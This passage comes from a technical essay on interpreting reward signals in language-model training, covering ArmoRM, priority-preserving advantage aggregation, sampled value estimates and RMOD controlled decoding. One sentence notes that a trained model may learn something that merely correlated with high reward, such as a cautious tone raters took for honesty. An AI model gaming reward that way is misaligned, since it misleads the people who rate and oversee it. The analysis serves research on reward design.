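- The proof bounds the difference between the joint advantage and a rescaled sum of the separate ones. By the exact split shown earlier, this difference is always zero. Separate normalisation leaves out the rescaling, so the proof doesn't cover the loss it is meant to limit.

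Even a correct version would concern the training signal. It could justify normalising rewards separately, but it wouldn't give anyone a forecast to read.

### Reward models with named scores

A short program can't check qualities such as honesty, so developers train reward models on human judgements. A single score for an answer, like a single Q-value, doesn't show which qualities contributed to it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore trained a reward model, ArmoRM, on separate ratings for qualities including honesty, verbosity and safety. A second network, called a gating network, sets how much each quality counts in a given context. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, ArmoRM scored better than GPT-4 acting as a judge and came close to a much larger reward model.

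Someone who looks only at the gating weights can misjudge why one answer scored higher than another. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.3, and two answers both score 0.9 for safety but 0.8 and 0.5 for helpfulness. The first answer's total is 0.09 higher, entirely because of helpfulness, although safety has the larger weight. Subtracting one answer's weighted scores from the other's, as an RDX does, reveals the source of the difference.

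*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) argues that sparse and diverse "reward experts" are easier to read and can be combined to suit different users. It cites another 2026 method that interprets an individual response's score by contrasting the experts' contributions instead of relying on the gating weights.

All of these methods explain the reward model's scores. ArmoRM would give an answer the same scores if a person had written it, so its scores can't explain why a language model wrote it. The trained model doesn't use the reward model when it writes, and it may have learned something that only correlated with high scores, such as a cautious tone that raters took for honesty. If a program generates several answers and uses the scores to pick one, the scores explain that choice, but not how the language model came to write the answers.

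### Forecasts for partial answers

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) come closer to estimating component values in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. They train language models by PPO with a critic that has two outputs, one for a primary reward such as correctness and one for an auxiliary reward such as brevity. Each output predicts its own reward at every token, and they compute a separate advantage from each.

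It then combines the two so that the auxiliary reward can't overrule the primary one. If they agree, it adds them, with a weight α on the auxiliary advantage. If they conflict, the result (leaving out a tiny constant) is

A = A_primary × [1 − tanh(α|A_auxiliary| / |A_primary|)]

If a token has advantages of −1 for correctness and +3 for brevity, a weighted sum with α = 0.5 gives +0.5, which rewards the token even though it made a correct answer less likely. The formula gives −0.1. Because the formula isn't a weighted sum, the separate advantages no longer add up to the one that trains the model. Each critic output is still trained only on its own reward, so it can still be read as a forecast of that reward.

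Yuan and colleagues built these forecasts to improve training. A developer could also use them to compare two continuations, but, as described earlier for PPO, the critic doesn't pick the tokens. The forecasts may also be inaccurate. Pavlenko and colleagues note that critics for language models are hard to train, because prompts lead to very different texts and there is little data on each. Critics also take a lot of compute. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, uses a critic as large as the agent, even though that critic forecasts only a single total.

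Component values can be estimated without a critic. To check their baselines, Pavlenko and colleagues took solutions to 100 mathematics problems and had the model write 32 confidence reports after each one. The average calibration score of these reports estimates the calibration reward the model will earn if it continues from that solution. Anyone with access to the model and the reward code could do this for every reward component and for two rival continuations. Doing so at every token would take too much sampling to be practical, but it is feasible for a single important decision. As with forecasts added to any finished agent, these estimates would describe what follows from each choice, but not necessarily why the model made it.

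The model may also predict rewards internally. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) gives reasons to expect that some neurons predict whether a partial answer will turn out correct. These neurons would predict a single reward, and testing whether they affect what the model writes would require altering them.

In Son, Bankes and colleagues' *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), separate forecasts do decide what the reader sees. Their program, RMOD, trains a value function for each objective to predict the final score from a partial answer. In one experiment, the scores to be predicted came from ArmoRM, which shows how a reward model's named scores can be turned into component values. While writing, the program repeats these steps:

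1. The language model proposes several continuations, typically 16 blocks of 16 tokens.
2. The value functions forecast each objective's final score for every block.
3. The program sets the weights, giving more to objectives that are doing badly.
4. It keeps the block with the highest weighted sum.

For the question about the drug, equal weights give 0.55 for the dose and 0.60 for the advice, so the program would choose the advice. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, it would choose the dose, which would score 0.70 against 0.54 for the advice. An explanation therefore has to include the weights used for that block.

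The forecasts are calculated as if the original model will write the rest of the answer unaided, but the program will keep selecting among its proposals. The forecasts add up correctly because they all share this assumption, but they probably underestimate the final scores. They also can't explain why the language model proposed those 16 blocks.

RMOD takes about ten times as long per token as the original model, so Son and colleagues trained another model to imitate its answers. They used GPT-4o to compare answers on helpfulness or harmlessness, whichever came out worse. RMOD beat the original model 59.1% of the time. The imitator, which runs at normal speed, beat the original 57.9% of the time. But the imitator generates answers without the value functions, so their forecasts no longer determine its output.
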